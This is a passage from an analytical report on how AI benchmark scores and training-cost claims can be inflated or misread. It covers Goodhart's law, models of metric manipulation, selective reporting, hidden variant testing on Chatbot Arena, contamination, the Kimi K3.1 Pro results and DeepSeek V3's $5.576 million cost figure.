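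In adversarial failure, somebody with different aims exploits the measure. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company's Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). An official can also create the problem by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. A ministry that paid laboratories for every model they released could expect many nearly identical models.

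*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that regressional failure does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both points are fair, since Goodhart was describing what happens under pressure, and luck distorts a ranking even when nobody cares about it. The broad list is still useful for judging accusations of gaming, because all four mechanisms are possible explanations when a model scores well and then disappoints its users, and three of them involve no dishonesty.

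*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. Suppose that, of a thousand models, ten were trained on leaked answers and score 95 regardless of ability, while only one honest model is good enough to score 95. Then ten of the eleven models that score 95 used the leak. Scores of 60 or 70 remain trustworthy, but politicians mostly quote the top scores.

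### A model of quality and gaming ability

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, built a mathematical model of adversarial failure. They had search engines, banks and colleges in mind, but the model applies equally to a ministry that uses test results to judge AI laboratories.

Each actor has two characteristics that the observer cannot see. Its true quality, η (eta), is the score it would report if nothing depended on the result. Its gaming ability, γ (gamma), is how cheaply it can raise that score without becoming any better. The observer sees only the reported score, x, and forms an assessment, y, by the rule

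y = βx + β₀.

The weight β (beta) is how many points the assessment rises for each extra point of score. The observer uses the constant β₀ to subtract the average amount of gaming. The observer wants y to be as close as possible to η, and the actors know the rule before they report.

An actor wants a high assessment, but gaming is costly. In the model, adding b points to the true score costs b² / (2mγ), so doubling the boost quadruples the cost. The number m is the same for every actor, and is higher when the test is easier to manipulate or more is at stake. Each added point improves the assessment by β. The cost of one more point, when the boost is already b, is b / (mγ). The actor keeps adding points until the cost of the next one equals the gain, which happens at b = mβγ. It therefore reports

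x = η + mβγ.

In an example with m = 1, laboratory A has a quality of 70 and a gaming ability of 2, while laboratory B has a quality of 66 and a gaming ability of 10. If the observer ignores the score (β = 0), the laboratories report 70 and 66. If β is 0.5, both report 71. If β is 1, B leads by 76 to 72, although neither laboratory's quality has changed.

If both laboratories had had a gaming ability of 5, they would have added the same number of points and A would have kept its lead. In this model, gaming destroys information only because actors differ in how well they do it and the observer cannot see the difference. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) showed that a statistician who knows the costs of manipulation can, under some cost structures, make predictions that are immune to it. But an official comparing laboratories in two countries rarely knows those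 costs.

The model can also describe actors who want to look weak, because in one version γ, how much an actor gains from a high assessment, can be negative. An actor with a quality of 70 and a γ of −4 would report 68 when m is 1 and β is 0.5. Huawei's incentive to look weak to American officials would fit this version. When some actors inflate their scores and others understate them, γ varies more and the scores become harder to interpret.

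### How the score loses information

Assume for now that quality and gaming ability are independent, so that good laboratories are no better or worse at gaming than bad ones. Let σ_η and σ_γ be the standard deviations of quality and gaming ability. The variance of the reported scores is then

σ_η² + m²β²σ_γ².

The first term comes from quality and the second from gaming. Dividing the first by the total gives the share of the variation that reflects quality:

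1 / (1 + k²β²), where k = mσ_γ / σ_η.

k measures how exposed the assessment is to gaming. It rises when the stakes rise, when the test becomes easier to manipulate, when actors differ more in gaming ability, or when they differ less in quality. The last condition matters for the contest between the United States and China because, as the best models converge, small differences in gaming can decide the ranking. With β fixed at 0.5, quality accounts for 80 percent of the variation in scores when k is 1, 50 percent when k is 2 and about 4 percent when k is 10. Gaming ability accounts for the rest, so at high stakes the score mainly identifies the laboratories best at raising scores.

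An observer who notices the problem will try to correct for it. Scores equalled quality before anyone had a reason to game, so an observer relying on old data would set the weight β at 1. With k at 2, actors then game so much that only 20 percent of the variation in scores reflects quality. In the independent case, the best weight for given data equals the share of variation due to quality, so new data would lead the observer to cut β to 0.2. Actors game much less at that weight, so quality accounts for 86 percent of the variation in the next set of scores, and the observer raises β again. If the observer keeps adjusting, β runs 1, 0.2, 0.86, 0.25, 0.80 and slowly approaches 0.5.

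At 0.5 the observer has no further reason to change, because the weight is the best one for the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point. A self-consistent weight of this kind must satisfy

β(1 + k²β²) = 1.

The self-consistent weight is 1 when k is 0, 0.5 when k is 2 and 0.2 when k is 10. This weight equals the share of variation that reflects quality, so the share falls from 100 percent to 50 percent and then to 20 percent as k rises.

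### Why it helps to commit to a lower weight

Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the observer can do better than the self-consistent weight by committing in advance to a lower one. The average squared error of the assessment is

(1 − β)² + k²β⁴,

in units where ignoring the score and treating every actor as average gives an error of 1. The first term is the cost of responding too little to real differences in quality, and the second is the cost of responding to gaming. The error is smallest when

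β + 2k²β³ = 1.

The self-consistent weight solves the same equation without the 2, so the committed weight is always lower when there is any gaming. The table shows both weights, along with the error of an observer who keeps the old weight of 1 and corrects only for the average amount of gaming. The weights for k = 1 match those in Frankel and Kartik's example.

| k | Self-consistent weight | Its error | Committed weight | Its error | Error at a weight of 1 |
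|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 100 |

When k is 2, cutting the weight from 0.50 to 0.42 discourages gaming enough to raise the share due to quality from 50 to 59 percent. The error from imperfect information falls from 0.50 to 0.41. But the observer now responds less to the score than the improved data would justify, which adds 0.05 and brings the total error to 0.46.

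That is a reduction of only 8 percent. Most of the benefit comes from abandoning the old weight of 1, at which the observer would do four times worse than by ignoring the score. An official who learns that a benchmark can be gamed should therefore worry more about taking its scores at face value than about finding the exact discount.

The commitment is also hard to keep. Once the scores have arrived, 59 percent of what they measure is quality, so the observer's best weight for them is 0.59. If laboratories expect the observer to switch to that weight, they will game more, and the weight will drift back to the self-consistent one. A government that had promised to give benchmarks little weight would have struggled to keep that promise in the week after DeepSeek released R1.

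Committing to underweight a measure helps only an observer whose decisions affect how much actors game it. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank or college among many cannot do this without losing out to its competitors. Most AI benchmarks also have many observers, including investors, customers, journalists and several governments. If one ministry underweights the scores, laboratories will game them just as much for everyone else, and the ministry will only make its own assessment worse. A licensing office that alone decides whether a chip may be exported is better placed, because it controls the reward for meeting its test.

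### Strong results before a collapse

Frankel and Kartik's actors report once, whereas laboratories publish results for years and build reputations. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) studies gaming over time, using a model in which an investor follows a startup's performance reports and can withdraw funding. A sound startup's results grow at an average rate of μ (mu), with random fluctuations. An unsound startup's results show no growth on average unless it spends resources to imitate a sound one. The investor can withdraw only at random times, and does so if the startup's reputation has fallen below a certain level.

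An unsound startup that cares enough about its future does not imitate all the time. When its reputation is very good it is in no danger, and when its reputation is very bad the expense is no longer worthwhile. It imitates most intensively at exactly the point where the investor is about to withdraw. If p is the probability that the startup is unsound and α (alpha) is how intensively an unsound startup imitates, an outsider should expect results to grow at a rate of

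μ × (1 − p + pα).

Suppose p is 0.2 and an unsound startup does not imitate a sound one. Expected growth is then 0.80μ. As doubts increase and p reaches 0.4, with α at 0.1, expected growth falls to 0.64μ. At the investor's limit, with p and α both at 0.6, it rises to 0.76μ. Measured performance therefore often spikes shortly before the investor pulls out, even though confidence has been falling. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest this may help explain the impressive figures that Luckin Coffee and Theranos reported not long before their investors withdrew.

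By the same logic, an AI laboratory has most reason to inflate its results when its backers, or a government that subsidises it, are losing patience. A sudden strong result at such a moment is worth retesting, but it does not prove gaming. Sound laboratories also produce good results under pressure, and the model's expected figure is an average over both kinds of laboratory.

Reducing random error in the test will not necessarily solve the problem. Ekmekci and colleagues found that an investor with frequent chances to withdraw can be worse off when reports become less noisy. An unsound startup that did nothing would quickly be exposed, so it puts more effort into imitating a sound one, and the investor learns little from the reports about which startups are sound. Less noise does help the investor when chances to withdraw are rare enough.

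*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a single test that decides whether an applicant is approved. If the test is noisy, a weak applicant who prepares hard may still fail through bad luck, so many do not try. A more precise test rewards preparation more reliably, so more weak applicants prepare. Once the test is very precise, further improvement barely changes the other applicants' results, and the additional weak applicants who prepare leave the examiner worse off. This problem disappears if the examiner can commit to a standard in advance. Adding a thousand questions of the same type to an AI benchmark may therefore reduce the role of luck while making it more worthwhile to prepare for the test.

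### When the assumptions fail

Leaderboards do not show k. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) approximates one part of it, ease of manipulation, by calculating how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer must train on to put a chosen model in first place. Differences in gaming ability between laboratories are harder to observe because laboratories have strong reasons to hide them. The figures in the table illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real benchmark.

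Gaming ability may also rise with real ability, since a laboratory with excellent engineers and plenty of compute can probably both build better models and tune them better to a test. When k is 2, the self-consistent weight stays at 0.5 whatever the correlation ρ (rho) between the two abilities, but the share of the variation in quality that the score can predict becomes (1 + ρ) / 2. A correlation of 0.5 raises that share from 50 to 75 percent, and −0.5 lowers it to 25 percent. The correlation would be negative if laboratories that could not compete on quality concentrated on gaming. Frankel and Kartik consider a negative correlation plausible for online sellers, because those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. It is hard to say which pattern is more common among AI developers, and it may differ between countries.

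The model also has no maximum score, while most benchmarks stop at 100 percent. If every laboratory can get its AI system close to the maximum, the scores bunch together and the observer loses information, even when all the laboratories are equally good at gaming.

A harder objection is that gaming ability may itself be worth measuring. A laboratory that can quickly raise a model's score on a given set of tasks may be able to adapt a model just as quickly to tasks that an army or a company chooses. Frankel and Kartik allow for this by letting the observer care partly about gaming ability, γ. When m is 2 and the two abilities are independent, the observer should still put less than the self-consistent weight on the score if γ makes up less than half of what it wants to know, and more than that weight if γ makes up more than half.

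Preparing for a test can also build the skill it measures. The basic model treats all preparation as waste, which is right when a laboratory trains its AI model to memorise answers, but wrong when training on thousands of new mathematics problems makes the AI model better at mathematics. Frankel and Kartik accept that an observer who values the effort itself may want to put more weight on the score. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) scores AI tools by whether programmers act on their suggestions about code, and argues that the most sophisticated way to game it would be to make the tool better, which is "indistinguishable from legitimate improvement". So when scores rise after a benchmark becomes important, part of the increase may be real, but the scores alone are not enough to determine how much.

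## How benchmark scores are inflated

A developer has four main ways to raise a published score without improving its model. It can report only the benchmarks on which the model does well, test many variants in private and publish the best result, train on the test tasks or close copies of them, or give its model better tools and more computing time than rival models get. Both American and Chinese firms have faced questions about these practices. How much outsiders can detect depends mainly on whether they can retest the model.

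### Reporting only the favourable benchmarks

Developers have many benchmarks to choose from, and no rule obliges them to publish every result. Suppose a laboratory compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, and each comparison is equally likely to go either way. The laboratory's model will win about ten, and has a 98 percent chance of winning at least six. By publishing only six wins, the laboratory can make its model look better than the rival even though every number is accurate.

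A developer can go further and take each score from a different model, as LeCun said Meta's Llama 4 team had done. The resulting table describes a model that nobody can use, because no single version achieved all the scores.

Moonshot's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, do not fit this pattern. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reproduces six of the company's comparisons with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kimi beat both models on three and lost to both on two. One of those losses was on a test of scientific computing, where Kimi scored 38, Opus 63 and Astra 68. Moonshot's July launch post for the previous model, *Kimi K3*, also placed that model behind the best American ones overall. A company set on hiding its weak results would have left out a test on which it trailed by 30 points, although Moonshot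 may have left out other weak results.

Omissions are fairly easy to spot. An outsider can list the benchmarks that rivals report, or that the same developer reported for its last model, and run the missing ones, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4. This works only if the model is available to test. A developer may also drop a benchmark for innocent reasons, such as the best models all scoring near the maximum or the answer key containing mistakes.

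### Testing many variants in private

Some of the unnamed models on Chatbot Arena, the best-known human-preference leaderboard, are unreleased variants that a developer is testing. The developer can later release one and leave the others' scores unpublished.

To find out how common this was, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected several thousand comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models which developer had made them. From answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta", they attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten to Google, one each to the Chinese developers Alibaba and StepFun, and none to DeepSeek. Meta was testing another 16 private variants on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images.

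A model's answer about who developed it is sometimes wrong, so these counts are approximate. Meta was also preparing for a launch during those three months, and other developers may test as heavily before theirs. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes on the leaderboard. They began investigating after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

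The researchers could not see the private variants' scores, so although they established that Meta had 27 variants to choose from, they could not establish whether it chose the highest-scoring one or how many points it gained.

### How much the best of many gains

Picking the best of many variants partly selects for luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, describe this with a model that, for equally good variants, comes down to

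score = true ability + σ × (√ρ × F + √(1 − ρ) × e).

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the random error. F is luck that all the variants share, for instance because the questions happen to suit them, and e is luck specific to one variant. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how closely the variants' scores move together.

Shared luck raises or lowers every variant equally, so it does not affect which one comes first. The winner is the variant with the highest e. If luck follows the normal bell curve, the highest of 27 independent draws is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore too high by an average of

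2.0 × σ × √(1 − ρ).

The table gives this average excess, in standard deviations, for different numbers of equally good variants.

| Variants tested | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 0.71 |

If a model's expected score on a 500-question test is 70 percent, the standard deviation of its score is about 2 percentage points. The best of 27 equally capable variants would score about 74 percent if their scores were independent, and just over 71 percent if their scores had a correlation of 0.9.

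Variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, so the correlation between their errors on a fixed test is well above zero. On the Arena, different visitors judge each variant, so the errors should be closer to independent. An outsider who sees only the published score doesn't know how many variants the developer tried or how similar they were.

### What the Arena's operators answered

Singh and colleagues first reported that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation. The revised paper gives about 50 points for twenty variants, although one of its summary boxes still has the older figure. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the size of the gain came from a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The two results support this objection, because a gain of 100 points from ten variants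 implies a standard deviation of about 65 points in the variants' scores, while a gain of 50 points from twenty implies about 27.

The operators estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues calculated about 18 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, but the formula they used gives somewhat high results for numbers this small. An exact calculation using the normal distribution gives 14. So the two sides disagree little about the effect of luck alone.

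Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree more about variants that really differ. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues expect the best of 50 to gain about 56 points. LMArena regards most of such a gain as legitimate, because a developer that finds and releases its most popular variant has given users a better model. This is a good argument for someone choosing a chatbot, but it is less convincing for an official who treats the ranking as a measure of technical ability, since a variant may win votes through its tone or layout. A developer that entered only one variant also could not select the best of several, and in another of the paper's simulations a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one for this reason.

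The researchers also experimented on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer benefits from that noise if it can keep the score of 1,069 and discard the 1,052. A 17-point lead means voters prefer the leading model only about 52 percent of the time. That is almost no evidence of greater ability, yet it made a difference of several places on a crowded leaderboard.

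The operators also argued that the advantage disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. How quickly it does depends on how many votes the variant had already collected. If the operators pool 2,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 later ones, half of the excess due to luck remains, and reducing it to a tenth takes 18,000 later votes. The inflation is therefore greatest around the launch, when journalists and officials are most likely to quote the ranking. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the operators planned to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

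The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and suspected only certain firms knew about the option. LMArena's initial response stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. This disappointed Willison, who thought it missed the main problem, which is that a developer can still try dozens of models, release one and quietly drop the rest.

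The operators' choices can also change a ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped receiving votes, although the operators listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on the questions visitors used to ask. In one simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, while the mix of questions was changing, changed the order of the other three. The loss of votes affected nearly nine in ten open-weight models and eight in ten proprietary ones. Any resulting error may therefore fall more heavily on Chinese developers, many of whose leading models are open-weight.

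### The 2026 audit of hidden selection

Nobody outside a laboratory knows how many variants it tried, so in September 2026 Yang and Chen asked how many hidden variants a laboratory could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing evidence of an advantage. The answer depends on the correlation between the variants, so the result for each lead is a curve.

The method was applied to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open-weight models by their average score on six fixed benchmarks. Ranking its 395 models implied 394 claims that a model was better than the one directly below it. For 391 of these, the lead was too small to support the claim even if the developer had tested only one variant. The median lead was about a sixth of its standard error, while a conventional one-sided test requires a lead of more than 1.6 standard errors.

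Only three claims still had support before Yang and Chen corrected for hidden selection. They assumed 27 hidden variants, a number taken from Meta's tests on the Arena, and a correlation of at least 0.56. None of the three claims remained supported under their main method, though it could not assess one of them because the two models being compared were too similar. A simpler correction that makes no assumption about correlation still supported that claim.

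The claim about the leaderboard's top model depends on how many hidden variants there were and how correlated they were. The model led by 2.6 standard errors, enough for the claim to hold with between 13 and 17 hidden variants at the measured correlations. For it to hold with 27, the correlation would have to be at least 0.69, or at least 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the calculation's other inputs. On a newer version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.0 standard errors passed every check.

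The correlation has no standard value. For one family of models that they trained themselves, Yang and Chen got 0.90 when they pooled all the questions and 0.46 when they used the average score on which the leaderboard ranks models. They got 0.92 when they treated whole school subjects, rather than single questions, as the units that could vary by chance. In the table above, the excess at a correlation of 0.9 is less than half the excess at 0.5, so a critic and a defender of the same score could each cite a defensible correlation that supports their case.

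The audit's finding matters most for claims that a country's best model has moved up one place, which usually need far more evidence than the ranking provides. Larger gaps between models further apart in the ranking are easier to establish. Many tiny leads are inevitable when hundreds of models have similar scores, and the audit does not show that the ranking is wrong or that any developer on the Open LLM Leaderboard tested variants in secret.

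### Training on test tasks or close copies

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. It can be deliberate, or it can happen by accident when a developer collects text from the web that includes the test. Training on close copies, such as reworded questions or new ones of the same type, can also raise a score, and a search of the training data for exact matches will miss these copies.

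Visitors to the Arena can ask whatever they like, but some prompts recur from month to month. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 conversations that the Arena had sent to Cohere's models and found that 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or 9 percent counting close matches. A developer with a large sample of one month's prompts therefore has a fair idea of the next month's. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data.

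They then measured how much training on such data could help a model. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model, identical except that Arena conversations made up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples. An AI judge compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions taken from the Arena. As a check, they also tested the copies on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam unrelated to the Arena.

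| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly, so the training taught the model to do well on a particular kind of question without making it better in general. LMArena pointed out that the test used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on the Arena itself. The experiment also did not show that Google or OpenAI had trained on their data, although Singh and colleagues thought it likely that some developers did.

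Training on real users' questions may not count as gaming, since learning what people ask is part of building a useful product. But Arena visitors are an unusual group. A released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

Outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's training data, but they can compare a model's scores on a public test and on fresh tasks. A lower score on the fresh tasks may mean that the model trained on the public test, which is called contamination, or that the fresh tasks are harder. If a model scores 80 percent on the public test and 70 on the fresh one, while models that could not have seen the public answers average 78 and 74, then difficulty explains about 4 points of the 10-point fall. The other 6 may come from contamination, training on similar tasks, or chance. Outsiders can also give the model the first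 half of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word.

Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, did well on fresh tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported results from a new, fully private test of office work, in which models produced spreadsheets, presentations and other documents from thousands of input files. K3 came second with a rating of 1,543, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (1,574) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (1,501). K3 beat the somewhat weaker Claude Opus 4.8 by almost 200 points, though the two were level on Artificial Analysis' broader index.

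K3's result on the private test is good evidence against contamination as the main explanation for its standing, because a model that owed its reputation to leaked answers should have done worse there. The comparison is indirect because the private test and the broader index measure different skills. A private test can also become less private over time. A developer that serves its own model over the internet receives every question a tester sends, and could train its next model on those questions unless an agreement or technical safeguard prevents it.

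### Better tools and larger budgets

A developer can also raise a model's score by changing the test conditions, without altering the test or the model. A model that solves a task 30 percent of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83 percent of the time. If the developer counts the best of five attempts for its own model but allows a rival's model only one, two equally capable models will get very different scores. Longer reasoning, web search and better software for running code can have similar effects.

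Moonshot's table for Kimi K3.1 Pro is open to this criticism because, as Franzen noted, it combined the company's own test results with scores reported elsewhere, and the agent software and test conditions differed. The mixture does not appear to have favoured Moonshot on its most striking result. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can carry out long tasks on a computer by typing commands, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7 percent, slightly behind Claude Opus 5.5. The independent tester Artificial Analysis measured 67 percent and put Kimi first.

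Independent tests do not always give models equal budgets either. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model produced 150 million tokens (short pieces of text) while completing the firm's index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. On the private office test, K3 had taken nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the American models in that test were also running at their maximum settings, so the test mostly compared models in their expensive modes.

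Testing a model with a large computing budget is a legitimate way to show the best it can do. The score becomes misleading when it appears without the cost, particularly in arguments about chips, because a country short of computing power could run the model that way for far fewer people. Outsiders can check the cost if the tester publishes the number of attempts, the software, the tokens used and the cost per task. Without those details, they can compare two models fairly only by running both again under the same conditions.

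### What Kimi K3.1 Pro's uneven gains prove

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 further training, and released it on 23 October 2026, three months after the original. These independent results from Artificial Analysis, collected by Franzen, show that the improvement was very uneven.

| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long computer tasks) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
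| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (broad expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (physics research) | 23% | 25% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |

The rise from K3's 13 percent to 67 percent on Terminal-Bench looks suspicious beside a rise from 47 to 52 percent on another test. Training on leaked Terminal-Bench tasks could produce that jump, but it would not explain the large gains on two other tests of work with software. Further training in using tools and recovering from mistakes would explain all three large gains, as well as the small gains on tests that depend more on knowledge. This training may have repaired a specific weakness, since 13 percent was oddly low for a model that had come second on a private test of office work.

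Extra computation probably raised the scores too. Huxiu's *Kimi半年三次道歉* (2026), an article from China Entrepreneur magazine, reported that K3.1 Pro used 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens as K3 on the same tasks, so even after Moonshot cut its prices by a third, users would pay 7 to 60 percent more for the same work. On 26 October the company apologised for "unnecessary" use of customers' allowances and said it was reducing the model's output length and its calls to helper agents. The launch scores predate that change, and a version that uses fewer tokens might not match them.

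The unevenness is weak evidence of gaming, because honest, targeted training produces the same pattern. New terminal tasks would be a better test. Outsiders can run them without Moonshot's permission because the model can be downloaded from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, although at 2.8 trillion parameters it needs a great deal of hardware. The model's poor result in scientific computing is one reason to run these tests, since a model with a general skill at terminal work might have come closer to its American rivals there.

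A single ranking gives little information. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on launch day that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and ahead of three leading American models on 53. Artificial Analysis's own page put it fourth, and Huxiu listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a Meta model with no public access among those ahead of it. Comparisons over time are even less reliable. K3 scored 57 on the index in July but 44 in the October comparison, evidently because Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between. Comparing July's 57 with October's 55 would suggest that Moonshot's model had got worse, when on the same version of the index it had gained 11 points.

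The launch also led a user of the social network X, Elshayib, to allege on 24 October that Moonshot had paid foreign influencers to promote Kimi and had asked them not to label the posts as paid partnerships. Huxiu reported on 30 October that the company had not responded. Its silence is not an admission, although it did deny a separate accusation from Anthropic that it had forwarded about 300,000 requests.

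If the allegation is true, Moonshot misled people about who was praising its model and why. The company had a motive to seek attention. Huxiu cited foreign reports that it had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong stock-market listing and had completed a funding round that valued it at about $50 billion before the new investment. The allegation affects Kimi's reputation but not the 67 percent result, because influencers cannot change the result of a test that Artificial Analysis runs itself.

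## Claims about training cost and chips, and products built to fit legal thresholds

Outsiders can check a test score by running the model again, but this doesn't show which chips, how much money or how much computing time went into training it. They depend much more on what the developer chooses to report for those figures.

A developer has several reasons to understate its training costs and chip use. Low figures make its engineers look efficient, which helps it raise money and recruit. If the developer is Chinese, they also support the argument that American export controls are failing. A developer that obtained banned chips also has a reason to omit them.

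### DeepSeek V3's $5.576 million

The most famous figure for training inputs is DeepSeek's cost estimate for V3, the model it released in December 2024 and later developed into R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies the number of GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
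| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The GPU-hours are consistent with the other figures in the report. DeepSeek said that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2,664,000. On the company's cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, pre-training would have taken about 54 days. But DeepSeek supplied all of these numbers, so their agreement shows only that its arithmetic is correct.

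*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) offers a more independent check. It used general formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the computation required, and predicted that training V3 would take 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours. That is within about 10 percent of what DeepSeek reported. Anyone can confirm V3's size by downloading it, but the prediction still relies on DeepSeek's own report of how much text it used for training. If the company used twice as much, the true number of GPU-hours would be roughly double.

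The hours are therefore plausible, but they cover only part of what V3 cost. DeepSeek said it excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see how much it contributed.) The table also omits salaries, the cost of serving users, and the cost of training the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

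DeepSeek disclosed the main exclusion in the report's introduction, right after the total. The abstract, which more people read, leaves it out and gives 2.788 million GPU-hours as the requirement for V3's "full training".

Even careful readers have misdescribed DeepSeek's $5 million figure. In *DeepSeek*, his April 2025 testimony to a House science subcommittee, Allen, who directs an AI centre at the think tank CSIS, said that the figure left out post-training. DeepSeek's table includes post-training, at a cost of $10,000. Allen was right, though, that the figure omits the hundreds of experiments before the final run, and that it is unfair to compare it with the hundreds of millions that American firms were said to need.

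### How readers used the figure

By February 2025, DeepSeek's training cost figure was part of a political argument. The Wire China's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) said the company had trained a model as good as GPT-4 "for just $5.6 million". It reported that this apparent fall in costs, along with R1's low prices, had sent technology shares plunging and started a debate about whether export controls worked. The article argued that computing power was still the key to a long-term advantage.

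The comparison later appeared in academic writing. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compared V3's $5.6 million with an estimated $50–100 million for GPT-4 and called V3 significantly more cost-efficient. That passage did not mention the costs excluded from V3's figure. Such a comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same kinds of cost. GPT-4 was also an older model, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time.

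Comparing hours of final training avoids some of these problems. The Llama figures below come from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), and the others come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

| Model | Developer's country | GPU-hours | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 30.84 million | H100 |
| Apertus-70B | Switzerland | about 6 million | H200 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 2.79 million | H800 |
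| gpt-oss-120b | United States | 2.1 million | H100 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | United States | about 1.38 million | H100 |

DeepSeek-V3 took about an eleventh of the GPU hours to train that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did, and performed as well or better. Most of the saving came from V3's design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. That is also a ratio of about eleven, and both developers trained on similar amounts of text, so hidden chips aren't needed to explain the saving. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model with a similar design, took fewer hours than V3.

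Timing and secrecy made the gap between DeepSeek's costs and American costs look larger. Allen judged that DeepSeek's January 2025 models were comparable to the best American models of the previous summer. Some of the methods that made them efficient were new, but American firms already knew others and had not published them, so all of the methods looked to the public like Chinese discoveries.

In September 2025 DeepSeek published a fuller account of R1 in *Nature*. It put the training that turned V3 into R1 at 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 rate. Like the first figure, this one can mislead because of what it omits, in this case the cost of V3 itself. Including V3 brings the total to $5.87 million, which still excludes the earlier research.

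### Which chips DeepSeek had

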